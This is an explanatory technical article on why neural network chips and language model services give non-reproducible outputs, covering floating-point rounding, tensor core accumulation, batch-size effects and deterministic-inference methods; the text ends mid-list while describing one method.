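# Predictability and reproducibility of neural network hardware

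## What does it mean for a neural network chip to be predictable or reproducible?

Dedicated neural network hardware consists of chips, or units inside chips, built mainly to run neural networks. Such a chip is predictable if someone can work out its output without running it, and reproducible if a second run, perhaps on another machine, gives the same output. Digital chips follow fixed logic but often return slightly different numbers for the same input, and chips that compute with electric currents or light have some physical noise in every result. This variation matters to testers who want to reproduce a failure and to auditors who want to confirm that a company ran the model it sold.

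### Networks and the chips that run them

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, every artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights (numbers set during training) and adds up the products. It then applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer.

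A whole layer can be computed as a single matrix multiplication if its weights are arranged in a table with one column per neuron and its inputs in another table with one row per input. *SparAMX* (2025) describes this mapping for language models. *Mitigating the Bandwidth Wall via Data-Streaming System-Accelerator Co-Design* (2026) reports that on a plain single-core processor, layers based on matrix multiplication take 99% of the running time of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Chip designers therefore build for matrix multiplication first, and they have done so in four rather different ways.

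Digital accelerators do arithmetic in ordinary binary logic, with a very large number of multipliers working at once. NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) contain tensor cores, units that multiply two 16 × 16 matrices with one instruction (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, *Hawkeye*, 2026). Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) uses a systolic array, which *MatrixFlow* (2025) describes as a grid of processors that each calculate and pass data to their neighbours in step. Phones and laptops carry smaller neural processing units (NPUs), such as the Apple Neural Engine. Groq's language processing unit (LPU) follows a schedule that a compiler fixes before the program starts.

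Digital spiking chips, such as Intel's Loihi, imitate nerve cells more closely. Each neuron keeps a running total of the pulses, called spikes, that reach it, and this total decays over time. When the total crosses a threshold, the neuron sends out a spike of its own. The chip still stores these totals as whole numbers in digital memory.

Analog in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. An input arrives as a voltage, the current through the cell equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The chip computes this weighted sum where the weights are stored, which saves the energy of moving them. The drawback is that no two cells are quite alike and the currents are noisy.

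Optical networks do something similar with light. Their components scale the strength of many beams, and detectors add the beams up. Researchers have also built networks from other physical systems, such as vibrating plates.

### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

Digital chips mostly hold network values as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The 16-bit format FP16 has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Its largest finite value is 65504. The gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. They are 1/1024 between 1 and 2, and 32 near 65504. After each operation, the hardware rounds the result to a value the format can hold.

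Badash and colleagues give a short example of what follows. Let a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1, all in FP16.

- (a + b) + c: the first sum is exactly 0, and adding 1 gives 1.
- a + (b + c): the first sum should be −65503, which FP16 cannot hold. The nearest values it can hold are −65504 and −65472, so the sum rounds to −65504 and the 1 disappears. Adding a then gives 0.

Each output value of a matrix multiplication is a sum of many products, often thousands. The order in which the chip adds these products, called the reduction order, can change the result because floating-point addition is not associative. Grouping the same numbers differently can give a different sum, unlike in exact arithmetic.

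Errors are usually less drastic than in this example, because many accelerators keep the running sum in a wider format than the inputs. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, reverse-engineered Apple's NPU and had it add 1024 ones to 4096. A pure 16-bit running sum would stay at 4096, since the gap between values there is 4 and each 1 rounds away. The engine returned 5116, close to the true 5120. A wide sum makes the errors smaller, but the result still depends on the order of addition. When Bryngelson computed the same sum as (a + b) + c and as a + (b + c), about 31% of the output elements differed, typically by one unit in the last place.

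### The ideal network and the deployed network

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes the ideal network, a mathematical function, from the deployed network, which runs on a machine. For an input x, the ideal network's output is f(x), computed in exact arithmetic on real numbers. The deployed network's output is r(x; E), where E is the deployment environment: the chip, the number format, the software and its optimisations, the order of operations, and any randomness in these. This notation omits the paper's symbol for the weights.

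The two rarely agree exactly, even if nothing in E is random, because the weights and intermediate results seldom fit the number format. For the three-number sum above, f gives 1. An environment that adds from the left also gives 1, but one that adds the last two numbers first gives 0. If the order varies randomly, Szász and colleagues let r(x; E) stand for the set of all outputs that could occur, here {0, 1}. This set is enough to tell whether a bad output is possible, but it doesn't include the probability of each output. On an analog chip, a whole range of nearby outputs is possible, and an engineer wants to know how likely each one is.

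### Five properties, and how they come apart

Determinism means that the same machine, with the same software, settings and workload, gives the same output every time. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter because it also requires different machines to produce identical bits. If one chip adds the example's three numbers from left to right and another starts with the last two, the first always returns 1 and the second always returns 0. Each chip is deterministic, but the result is not bitwise reproducible across the two. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *OPEN-1B*, a report on a language model whose training outsiders can replay. They note that a framework's "deterministic mode" usually guarantees only determinism.

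Neither property has much to do with accuracy. The second chip is as repeatable as the first, but it is always wrong. Conversely, Arm's *What is reproducibility?* points out that two results can both fall within an acceptable error and still have different bits.

Servers process requests in groups, called batches, and a computation is batch-invariant if the output for one request does not depend on how many others the chip processes with it. Suppose the left-adding chip switches to the other order whenever two or more requests arrive together. The chip is still deterministic, because running the same workload again gives the same outputs, and a second chip with the same switching rule would match it bit for bit. But a user who sends the sum once on its own and again alongside other requests gets 1 and then 0. A chip can also be nondeterministic even if the number of requests has no effect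 on its output, for example when the order of addition depends on which partial result arrives first.

Predictability means that someone can work out the output, or its probability distribution, without running that particular chip. The chip with the race is predictable if its odds are known, say an output of 1 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest, although no single run is certain. A sealed chip whose maker keeps the adding order secret may give the same output every time, but an outsider with no chip of that design can't calculate the output beforehand.

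Reconstruction means recomputing a past run from records, either exactly or within a stated tolerance. If the racing chip logs the order of each addition, anyone can recompute yesterday's result, even though nobody could have predicted it. The chip that switches with load is deterministic, but its run can't be reconstructed if the operator didn't record the batch size. An investigator would know that the user received either 1 or 0 but couldn't calculate which.

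Real hardware shows such mixtures. On Apple's M1, Bryngelson got identical bytes from 200 repeats of a matrix multiplication, and one row of data gave the same bits in batches of 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128, so the M1's engine was deterministic and batch-invariant in these tests. The newer M5 gave a different result in at least one case. A partial sum of 2049, halfway between two FP16 values, came out as 2048 on the M1 and 2050 on the M5. Bryngelson could not determine whether the rounding rule had changed or whether the M5's wider sum was slightly above the halfway point.

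The boundary is similar for GPUs. *Stateful Worlds, Stateless Elasticity* (2026) tested a world model, a network that simulates an environment step by step. Sessions with the same random seed produced bit-identical output on different GPUs of the same architecture, but diverged in the first block of output when the architectures differed.

Authors use these words differently, so readers need to know what was held fixed to interpret a published claim. Arm treats reproducibility and determinism as synonyms. NVIDIA offers three levels of "determinism" for sums in one of its software libraries: no guarantee, the same result on every run on one GPU, and the same result on different GPUs. The last is bitwise reproducibility among NVIDIA's own products. *BlockLock* (2026) defines a "bitwise reproducibility contract" for a fixed deployment, with the same hardware, software and precision, and requires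 identical bits under any compatible schedule of companion requests. This is closer to batch invariance.

### Randomness that someone put there

Language models complicate reproducibility because their output normally varies by design. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a separate routine, the sampler, picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the sampler more likely to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

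Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Horace He examined this in a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The passage that Willison (2025) quotes attributes the variation mostly to changing server load, which changes the batch size. Whatever the cause, the remaining variation is in r(x; E). A difference in the last bits has no visible effect when one token is well ahead, but it can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Every later token then depends on the changed one.

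The sampler's own randomness is much easier to manage. It comes from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a fixed sequence, so an operator who records the seed can repeat the draws on the same machine. The same seed may give different draws on another machine, so the sampler can be deterministic without being bitwise reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues note that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different sequences from one seed.

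*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that removing nondeterminism does not always improve a model that is meant to be probabilistic, particularly if its users care more about the spread of outputs than about any single one. This seems right for the sampler, which is meant to produce variety, but is much less persuasive for rounding. Nobody chose the distribution that fluctuating batch sizes produce, and an operator can still get varied outputs from hardware that computes the same probabilities each time, because the sampler makes a fresh draw from them.

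### Repeating a computation without understanding it

All five properties concern which numbers a chip produces, not why. A chip may be perfectly repeatable even if nobody can explain its outputs.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the intermediate values that several generations of NVIDIA GPUs compute. This is about as exact as reproduction can be. The program models each rounding step and the order of each sum, and Cankaya checked it on a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about four billion weights. Someone who steps through the emulation can follow the arithmetic but won't find an explanation of why the model assigns one word a higher probability than another, because that depends on the weights that training produced.

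An engineer can also understand a circuit whose behavior doesn't repeat exactly. For example, an analog circuit with a single weight might compare a temperature reading with a limit and switch on a fan when the reading passes it. Noise makes the voltage slightly different on every reading, so close to the limit the fan may start one time and stay off the next. The engineer can still explain the circuit's behavior completely. Conversely, an auditor can repeat a computation without understanding it. If the auditor recomputes a language model's answer and the bits match, that is strong evidence that the stated model produced the answer on the stated hardware, but it doesn't show whether the answer was any good.

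## Why can the same input give different outputs on digital chips?

A digital chip usually returns the same bits when it repeats the same workload with the same software. Users see different outputs mainly because the request ran on another type of chip, an update replaced part of the software, or the server was handling a different number of requests. Each of these can change how the hardware groups and orders its additions. Some operations vary randomly from run to run, but language models rarely use them to generate text.

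### Inside a tensor core

To compute each output value in a layer with 4,096 inputs, a tensor core adds 4,096 products, a few at a time. NVIDIA does not document exactly how it does this addition. Khattak and Mikaitis worked out the details for eleven GPU models in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025). They ran specially chosen inputs, built a software model from the results and corrected it until it matched real GPUs on random inputs. On an A100 with 16-bit inputs, the steps are as follows.

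1. The core multiplies eight pairs of numbers without rounding.
2. It finds the largest exponent among the eight products and the running total, and shifts the other numbers to match it, much as a person lines up decimal points before adding a column of figures.
3. It keeps 24 binary places after the point and cuts off everything beyond them, without rounding.
4. It adds the nine aligned numbers, truncates the sum to the 32-bit format FP32 and uses the result as the new running total.

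The order of the products within a group doesn't affect the result, as *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) also found, because the chip truncates the products before adding them. But which products are grouped together matters a great deal, because a small product can be kept in a group of other small numbers and lost entirely in a group that contains a large one.

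NVIDIA fixes the group size and the number of binary places in the circuit, and has changed both over the years. These are the values that Khattak and Mikaitis found for 16-bit inputs:

| Chip | Products per group | Binary places kept |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 |
| A100, L40S | 8 | 24 |
| H100, B200 | 16 | 25 |

A sum of 4,096 products therefore takes 1,024 groups on a V100 and 256 on an H100, with a truncation after each group. AMD's chips compute these sums quite differently from both, according to *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026). No standard specifies how chips should compute them. Rounding properly after every addition would take more circuitry, and neural networks tend to tolerate the errors.

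Even two products of equal value can affect a sum differently. Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add 2.25 and two copies of 2⁻²³, a number near the limit of what the chip keeps. The two tiny numbers counted toward the result when the 2.25 was computed as 1.5 × 1.5, but were lost when it was computed as 1 × 2.25. The core leaves the product of 1.5 and 1.5 in an unadjusted form with a smaller exponent, so it shifts the tiny numbers one place less and keeps them.

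Software also has some influence at this level, because a chip may offer several instructions that do the same job with different arithmetic. For 8-bit inputs, one H100 instruction converts the numbers to 16 bits and uses the circuits described above. Another uses circuits built for 8-bit numbers, which add 32 products at a time and keep only 13 binary places.

### Above the tensor core

A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, determines how the tensor cores' partial results are combined. It divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's processor cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a 1024 × 1024 output, which makes only 64 tiles of 128 × 128. An A100 has 108 processor cores, so 44 would sit idle.

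A kernel can use the idle cores by splitting each long sum into pieces, having different cores total the pieces, and then adding the subtotals. Programmers call this split-K. It's faster for small matrices, but it groups the additions differently, so the last bits may change. Batch size can affect the result because more requests add rows to the input matrix and tiles to the output, until splitting is no longer worthwhile. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels and picks one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and a library update can change which one it picks.

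A short program in He's post demonstrates the effect. It multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by as much as 1669.25. The inputs run from −1000 to 1000, so products as large as a million mostly cancel, which leaves rounding errors that are large relative to the sum. Differences in a real network are far smaller. The program returns exactly the same discrepancy every time it runs on the same system.

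The number of GPUs can also change the output. When several GPUs share a layer, each may compute part of a sum, and the split depends on how many GPUs are used.

Once a sum is complete, the GPU commonly stores it in BF16, a 16-bit format that has the range of FP32 but only seven fraction bits. This rounding can enlarge a difference or hide it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Neighbouring BF16 values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078 when 1 is added. If either small number is added to 1 first, the result rounds to 1, and adding the other small number gives 1 again. In FP32 both orders give the same bits.

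Networks also need exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. NVIDIA's GPUs approximate these with hardware lookup tables that differ between architectures. Cankaya found that the results repeat exactly but can be up to two units in the last place away from the correctly rounded value. Sines and cosines, which many language models use to encode a token's position, come from a software library, and different versions of the library return different results for a fraction of inputs. Compilers can also change results by merging a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice.

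| Step | Can another chip model change it? | Can another software version change it? | Can another batch size change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one group in a tensor core | Yes | Only through a different instruction | Only through a different instruction |
| Combining partial sums | Yes, if the library picks another kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Exponentials and similar functions | Yes | Yes, through the library or compiler | Rarely |

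### The L40S and the A100

Badash and colleagues open their paper with an example in which two chips seem to add differently. They multiply the FP16 vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001) element by element and add the products. The exact total is about 0.002, but they report 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

The paper's later sections contradict the obvious explanation that the two chips' tensor cores work differently. They report that the L40S's Ada Lovelace architecture follows the same structure as the A100's Ampere architecture. Khattak and Mikaitis also found that the two chips' tensor cores behave identically for 16-bit inputs.

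In the recovered Ampere model, the example's four products (65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001) all fit into one group of eight. The largest exponent is 15, so with 24 binary places the smallest amount kept after alignment is 2¹⁵ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that and becomes 0, and the two large products cancel. The model therefore predicts 0 for both chips, which matches the L40S's result but does not explain the A100's.

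The most likely cause is the kernel. If the A100's kernel kept separate totals for the odd and even positions, the large products would cancel in one total and the small ones would add up to 0.002 in the other. Adding from left to right in FP32 would give 0.001, because the first small product would be added to a large number and lost to rounding. There is good evidence that the library treats these chips differently. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications through cuBLAS on both chips. The bits differed in all seven, which they attribute to the library choosing different kernels.

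A labelling error would also fit the reported numbers. An H100 keeps one more binary place, so 2⁻¹⁰ from each small product would survive, and the total would be 0.00195, which prints as 0.0020. Badash and colleagues don't name the kernel behind either number, so we can't tell from the arithmetic which explanation is right. The example shows how sensitive a sum can be, but it's weak evidence of any difference between the two chips' tensor cores.

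### Races and batch sizes

A common explanation for varying outputs was that GPUs do many things at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues wrote that thread scheduling determines the order of a sum, and He quotes their passage as an example of this explanation, which he disputes.

Suppose 100 cores must each add a number to the same memory location. Atomic addition guarantees that every number is included in the sum, but it doesn't guarantee the order. The order depends on which core is waiting for memory, what is in the cache, and even how hot the chip is, since heat affects its clock speed. Two identical runs can therefore add the same numbers in different orders and return different bits. Nobody could predict the result from any practical record of settings and software versions.

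Horace He objects that language models hardly ever use atomic additions when they generate text. In his test, multiplying the same two 2048 × 2048 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave bit-identical results every time, even though the GPU worked in parallel. When a batch has enough rows, a kernel can avoid atomic additions by having each core complete whole sums on its own. When a kernel does split a sum, it can store the subtotals and add them in a set order, with little loss of speed.

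He instead blames the server's changing load, which changes the batch size and can make the library switch kernels. A server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, but a user controls only one of those requests. According to the post, ordinary processors and Google's TPUs would have the same problem.

To measure the effect, He sent one request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The prompt asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, and each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

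He then repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the diagnosis, because the GPU was still working in parallel and only the dependence on batch size was gone. However, the experiment covered only one model and one prompt. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the team behind another program for serving language models, adopts the same explanation and builds on He's kernels, so it is more an endorsement than an independent test.

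The disagreement does not affect Yuan and colleagues' measurements, because they deliberately changed the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU type. These changes alter the order of addition whether or not any threads race each other.

### What stays the same under fixed conditions

Cankaya tested this more broadly, with models from five families and two widely used programs for running them, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Cankaya used rented GPUs and unmodified software, with no special settings for determinism turned on. Prompts were typically 10,000 tokens long. Every run received the same preset text at each step, so that a changed token would not affect later comparisons. Cankaya compared internal values and token probabilities between runs.

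Repeated runs of the same batch matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, kernel variant and division of work among GPUs were all held constant. Different physical A100s matched too, including cards from two cloud companies with different connectors. Manufacturers often disable faulty cores on a chip, but every card of one model has the same number of working cores and the same adding circuits. So on digital chips, slight manufacturing differences between cards don't affect the results, at least when the cards work properly.

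The exceptions came from models whose weights are stored as small integers, which the GPU must convert back before use. Some conversion kernels use atomic additions. Qwen 3 8B, in an integer format called GPTQ, gave repeatable results with a kernel named Marlin. When Cankaya turned Marlin off, vLLM fell back on a kernel named ExLlama, and identical runs began to differ even though the weights had not changed. Kimi-K2-Thinking varied for a similar reason. Training is more exposed because some kernels that compute weight updates also use atomic additions.

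Changing the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together, usually changed the result. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so a long prompt can fill the GPU by itself. In these tests, batch size stopped affecting the result above roughly 4,000 tokens. When the model writes, it processes one new token per request at a time. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, then gave identical results, but these matches became rarer as the text grew longer. The contents of the other requests never affected the result.

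Software updates could have a larger effect. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B by 1–5%. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and the percentage is the size of the change relative to that of the whole list. The difference grew from layer to layer. Cankaya traces the difference to changes in which kernels the library selects. Updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the A100, and the release notes list no kernel changes for that chip.

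Cankaya also gives a rough ranking of causes by the size of their effect:

1. the number format of the weights and calculations
2. the method used to compute attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another
3. the GPU model
4. the remaining factors, including batch size and the division of work among GPUs

Batch size comes last here, although He calls it the main reason that answers vary. Both can be true because an operator may keep the same number format and GPU model for months, while the batch size can change from one token to the next. Even a small effect can change the answer if the model is close to choosing a different word.

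Kernel selection caused trouble before language models made it conspicuous. In 2023, Schlögl, Hofmann and Böhme ran image-recognition networks on 75 platforms for *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. On ordinary processors, they traced the deviations mainly to differences in the use of instructions that handle several numbers at once. On GPUs, the main cause was software that chose among convolution algorithms while the program was running. (A convolution applies the same small set of weights across an image.)

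Such choices can bring back a little real randomness. Some programs use autotuning, which times several kernel configurations on the machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and it chose the same configuration on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the winner for one shape in nine, because two candidates were almost equally fast. Every run with the chosen kernel may be repeatable, but a restart could lead to a different choice. An operator who had recorded only the chip and the software version would then not know why the outputs had changed.

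Some mismatches come from unnoticed differences in the input. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts, and up to 37.6% of cases falsely appeared to show a hardware difference. They then used the same date in every prompt and reran the tests.

### From the last bit to a different answer

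A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. At temperature 0, a last-bit difference in the scores changes the text only when the two highest scores are nearly tied.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with the same preceding text, "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, exactly the gap between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32. The gaps to the other listed tokens are also close to multiples of 0.125. The scores were therefore probably BF16 numbers in that range, and a single step in the last bit was enough to shift the probabilities by several percentage points and erase the lead of "know".

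Near-ties between the top two scores are uncommon but frequent enough to matter. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between these scores at 2.6 million positions in generated text. The typical gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, which is far too large for rounding to close. The gap was below 0.1 at about 1% of positions. Switching between GPU types in BF16 typically changed the gap by 0.063.

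In their model, the share of positions with a gap below x is about ρx for small gaps, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. If hardware differences shift the gap by d, they can change the winner only where the gap is smaller than d and the shift narrows it. Half of all shifts narrow the gap, so the chance of a flip at one token is about p = ρd/2, and the chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

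With ρ = 0.1 and d = 0.063, p is about 0.3%, so an answer of 100 tokens has a 27% chance of diverging and one of 1,000 tokens has a 96% chance. These figures use one typical value of d, whereas Cooper and colleagues used the whole measured distribution. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates, which is decent for a model that treats the gap and the shift as independent. The model also implies that using extra precision to cut d by a factor of ten cuts p by the same factor, so flips become rarer but never quite disappear.

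Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of questions at temperature 0. In BF16, the models produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types for 31% to 100% of the questions in a set. On a single GPU, where only the batch composition varied, up to 25% of the paired answers differed.

After a flip, the two answers may still mean the same thing, as with Feynman's birthplace. But in a long chain of reasoning, one different word early on can lead to a different method and sometimes a different result.

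Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects test scores by running four models under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (the L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answer to the same problem had a standard deviation of 9,190 tokens on average.

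AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and the spread of 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, and their answer lengths varied by about 120 to 210 tokens. But Yuan and colleagues limited those models to 2,048 tokens and the reasoning models to 32,768, which explains some of the difference in how much answer lengths varied.

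The link to rounding is much better supported than the headline numbers. On MATH500, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations in BF16, compared with only 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues also saw slightly more variation in token probabilities on A100s than on L40S cards, and suggested that differences in the hardware's floating-point arithmetic were the cause. But Khattak and Mikaitis found the two chips' tensor cores identical for BF16, so the choice of kernels seems a better guess.

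Averaging many answers sampled at a higher temperature makes the scores steadier, but it also makes the hardware's effect harder to isolate. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 16 sampled runs on AIME'24, the DeepSeek model's mean accuracy still varied between configurations, with a standard deviation of 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 runs, the standard deviations were 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Because FP32 varied more than BF16 with 64 runs, ordinary sampling noise probably explains much of the remaining variation.

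## Can digital chips be made to repeat a result exactly?

Yes, but doing so slows them down by an amount that depends on what may change between the two runs. On a fixed set of GPUs, software can now make a language model repeat an answer exactly under any load, with each token taking roughly 4–17% longer. Getting the same bits from different makers' chips is much harder, and one training run that managed it was five to seven times slower than normal.

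### Repeating a result on one machine

Atomic additions are fairly easy to replace with stored subtotals that the GPU adds in a set order. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, timed both methods on sums of about four million numbers. The best fixed-order version was 0.2% slower than the atomic one on a V100 and 4.5% slower on a newer GH200. On an AMD MI250X, a fixed-order version was the fastest.

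PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for neural networks, has a setting that allows only deterministic operations. The setting can make operations that add values at irregular positions in memory much slower. One of them, index_add, took 161 microseconds on an H100 with the setting on and 13 with it off. Another, scatter_reduce, stopped with an error because PyTorch had no deterministic version of it.

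Graph neural networks, which combine information from linked items, rely heavily on such operations. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times from identical inputs and got 1,000 different sets of weights. The deterministic setting removed the variation but lengthened each training run from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes the same remedy for training, with a separate buffer for each processor core's share of the weight updates. The engineers wanted repeatable training mainly for debugging, because a sudden jump in the training error is easier to trace if they can reproduce it.

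These measures don't prevent results from changing with a new driver or another type of chip. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose operators must all use the same GPU model, driver and software package, so that outsiders can check an answer by recomputing it. In 10,000 runs on two separate H100 machines, all outputs matched to the last bit, including the scores used to choose each token. Outputs from an A100 never matched those from an H100. The service's matrix kernels reached 95–98% of the speed of NVIDIA's library.

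During testing, Alves and colleagues also found variation caused by faulty memory, which fixing the order of addition can't prevent. They dealt with it by turning on the GPU's error correction.

### Keeping the load out of the result

A batch-invariant kernel keeps the same order of addition at every load. For matrix multiplication, the simplest way is to use one tile size and never split a sum between cores. Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower this way. The slowdown was especially large for small batches, which leave many cores idle.

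Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because it sums over all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. An ordinary kernel chooses how many pieces to split these sums into based on the load. A batch-invariant kernel can fix the size of the pieces. With pieces of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text always gives three full pieces and one of 232, and the load affects only which cores process them.

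DeepSeek's engineers use two attention kernels. One keeps each text on a single core, which works well when there are enough texts to fill the GPU. The other spreads a text over several cores when some would otherwise be idle, and adds numbers in the same order as the first. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no timings with its description of the kernels.

Batch invariance is no longer limited to NVIDIA chips. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation also lists AMD and Intel chips, and a separate vLLM page covers Huawei's Ascend processors. But chips from different makers may still give different results.

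The setting also doesn't guarantee that a particular model is invariant. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tested vLLM's first version on several small models, and every model's output still changed with the batch. They did not test the model that vLLM's developers had used. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found a later version invariant on two larger models. They also found that in SGLang's deterministic mode, randomly sampled answers changed when a neighbouring request used a different sampling method, even with a fixed seed.

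### Is the lost speed wasted?

*LLM-42* (2026) argues that batch-invariant kernels are a poor fit for real services. In its test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. It proposes generating text with the ordinary kernels, then using a fixed order of addition to check only the requests that need repeatability, and redoing any tokens that differ.

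Two other methods keep most of the fast kernels. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* fix the shape of the batch, for example by always processing four rows even if fewer requests are waiting. This works because, at a given batch size, many ordinary kernels give a request the same result whichever row it is in and whatever the other rows contain. Detent instead fixes the few values through which the batch size affects the choice of kernel, after an operator has tuned them for the expected traffic.

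| Method | Time relative to the ordinary mode |
|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, from Thinking Machines Lab | 1.6 times (42 seconds instead of 26) |
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, measured by Xin and colleagues | 1.67–10.3 times |
| Fixed batch shape in vLLM, from *BlockLock* | 1.05–1.07 times |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times |

The tests used different models and workloads, so small differences between rows mean little. The highest figures for the deterministic modes are also somewhat misleading, because in those tests requests arrived faster than the slower software could handle them, and the growing wait added to the measured times. When Xin and colleagues gave each system a load it could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report.

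Detent's figures depend on good tuning. One test with long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings chosen for short chats as with settings chosen for that test. All the results come from Detent's designers, who also tested their own adaptation of LLM-42. That adaptation was 15–20% slower than Detent when only 2% of requests had to be repeatable. But for long documents processed in bulk, it was slightly faster when no more than 20% of requests had to be repeatable.

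The 56% loss is real, but it mostly reflects early kernels. Whether even a 10% loss is worthwhile depends on the use. Xin and colleagues tested models on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Changing the load on an ordinary server changed the final answer to 33 problems for one model and 16 for another. Accuracy barely changed, and making the server repeatable didn't improve it, so repeatability offers little to someone who only wants a chatbot's help with homework.

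Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers, gives a much better reason to make results repeat exactly. One program generates the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token, and training can go wrong if their probabilities differ. With ordinary software, the probabilities matched exactly on only 1.0–47.7% of tokens. In one experiment, the ordinary run's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436, while a run with Detent kept improving and reached 0.843. The experiment compared a single run of each kind, on a small model and with a recipe already known to fail in BF16, so it shows that rounding differences can ruin a training run but not how often they do.

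### The same bits from different chips

Batch-invariant kernels usually give different bits on an A100 and an H100, because tensor cores add numbers differently from one generation to the next. As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for every calculation. Rounding differences remain, because NVIDIA's library still picks a different kernel for each chip, but they are too small to change most answers. LayerCast is slow because the GPU writes a full FP32 copy of the weights to memory and reads it back.

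ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in September 2026, removes the differences from the linear layers, the matrix multiplications that make up most of a language model's work. It follows four rules:

- It avoids tensor cores and uses an ordinary multiply-and-add instruction, whose rounding an international standard specifies exactly.
- It chooses each kernel from the shape of the matrices alone and never by timing the options on the machine.
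- When it splits a sum, it adds the subtotals in a set order.
- For batches of up to 64 rows, the way it splits a sum doesn't depend on the batch size.

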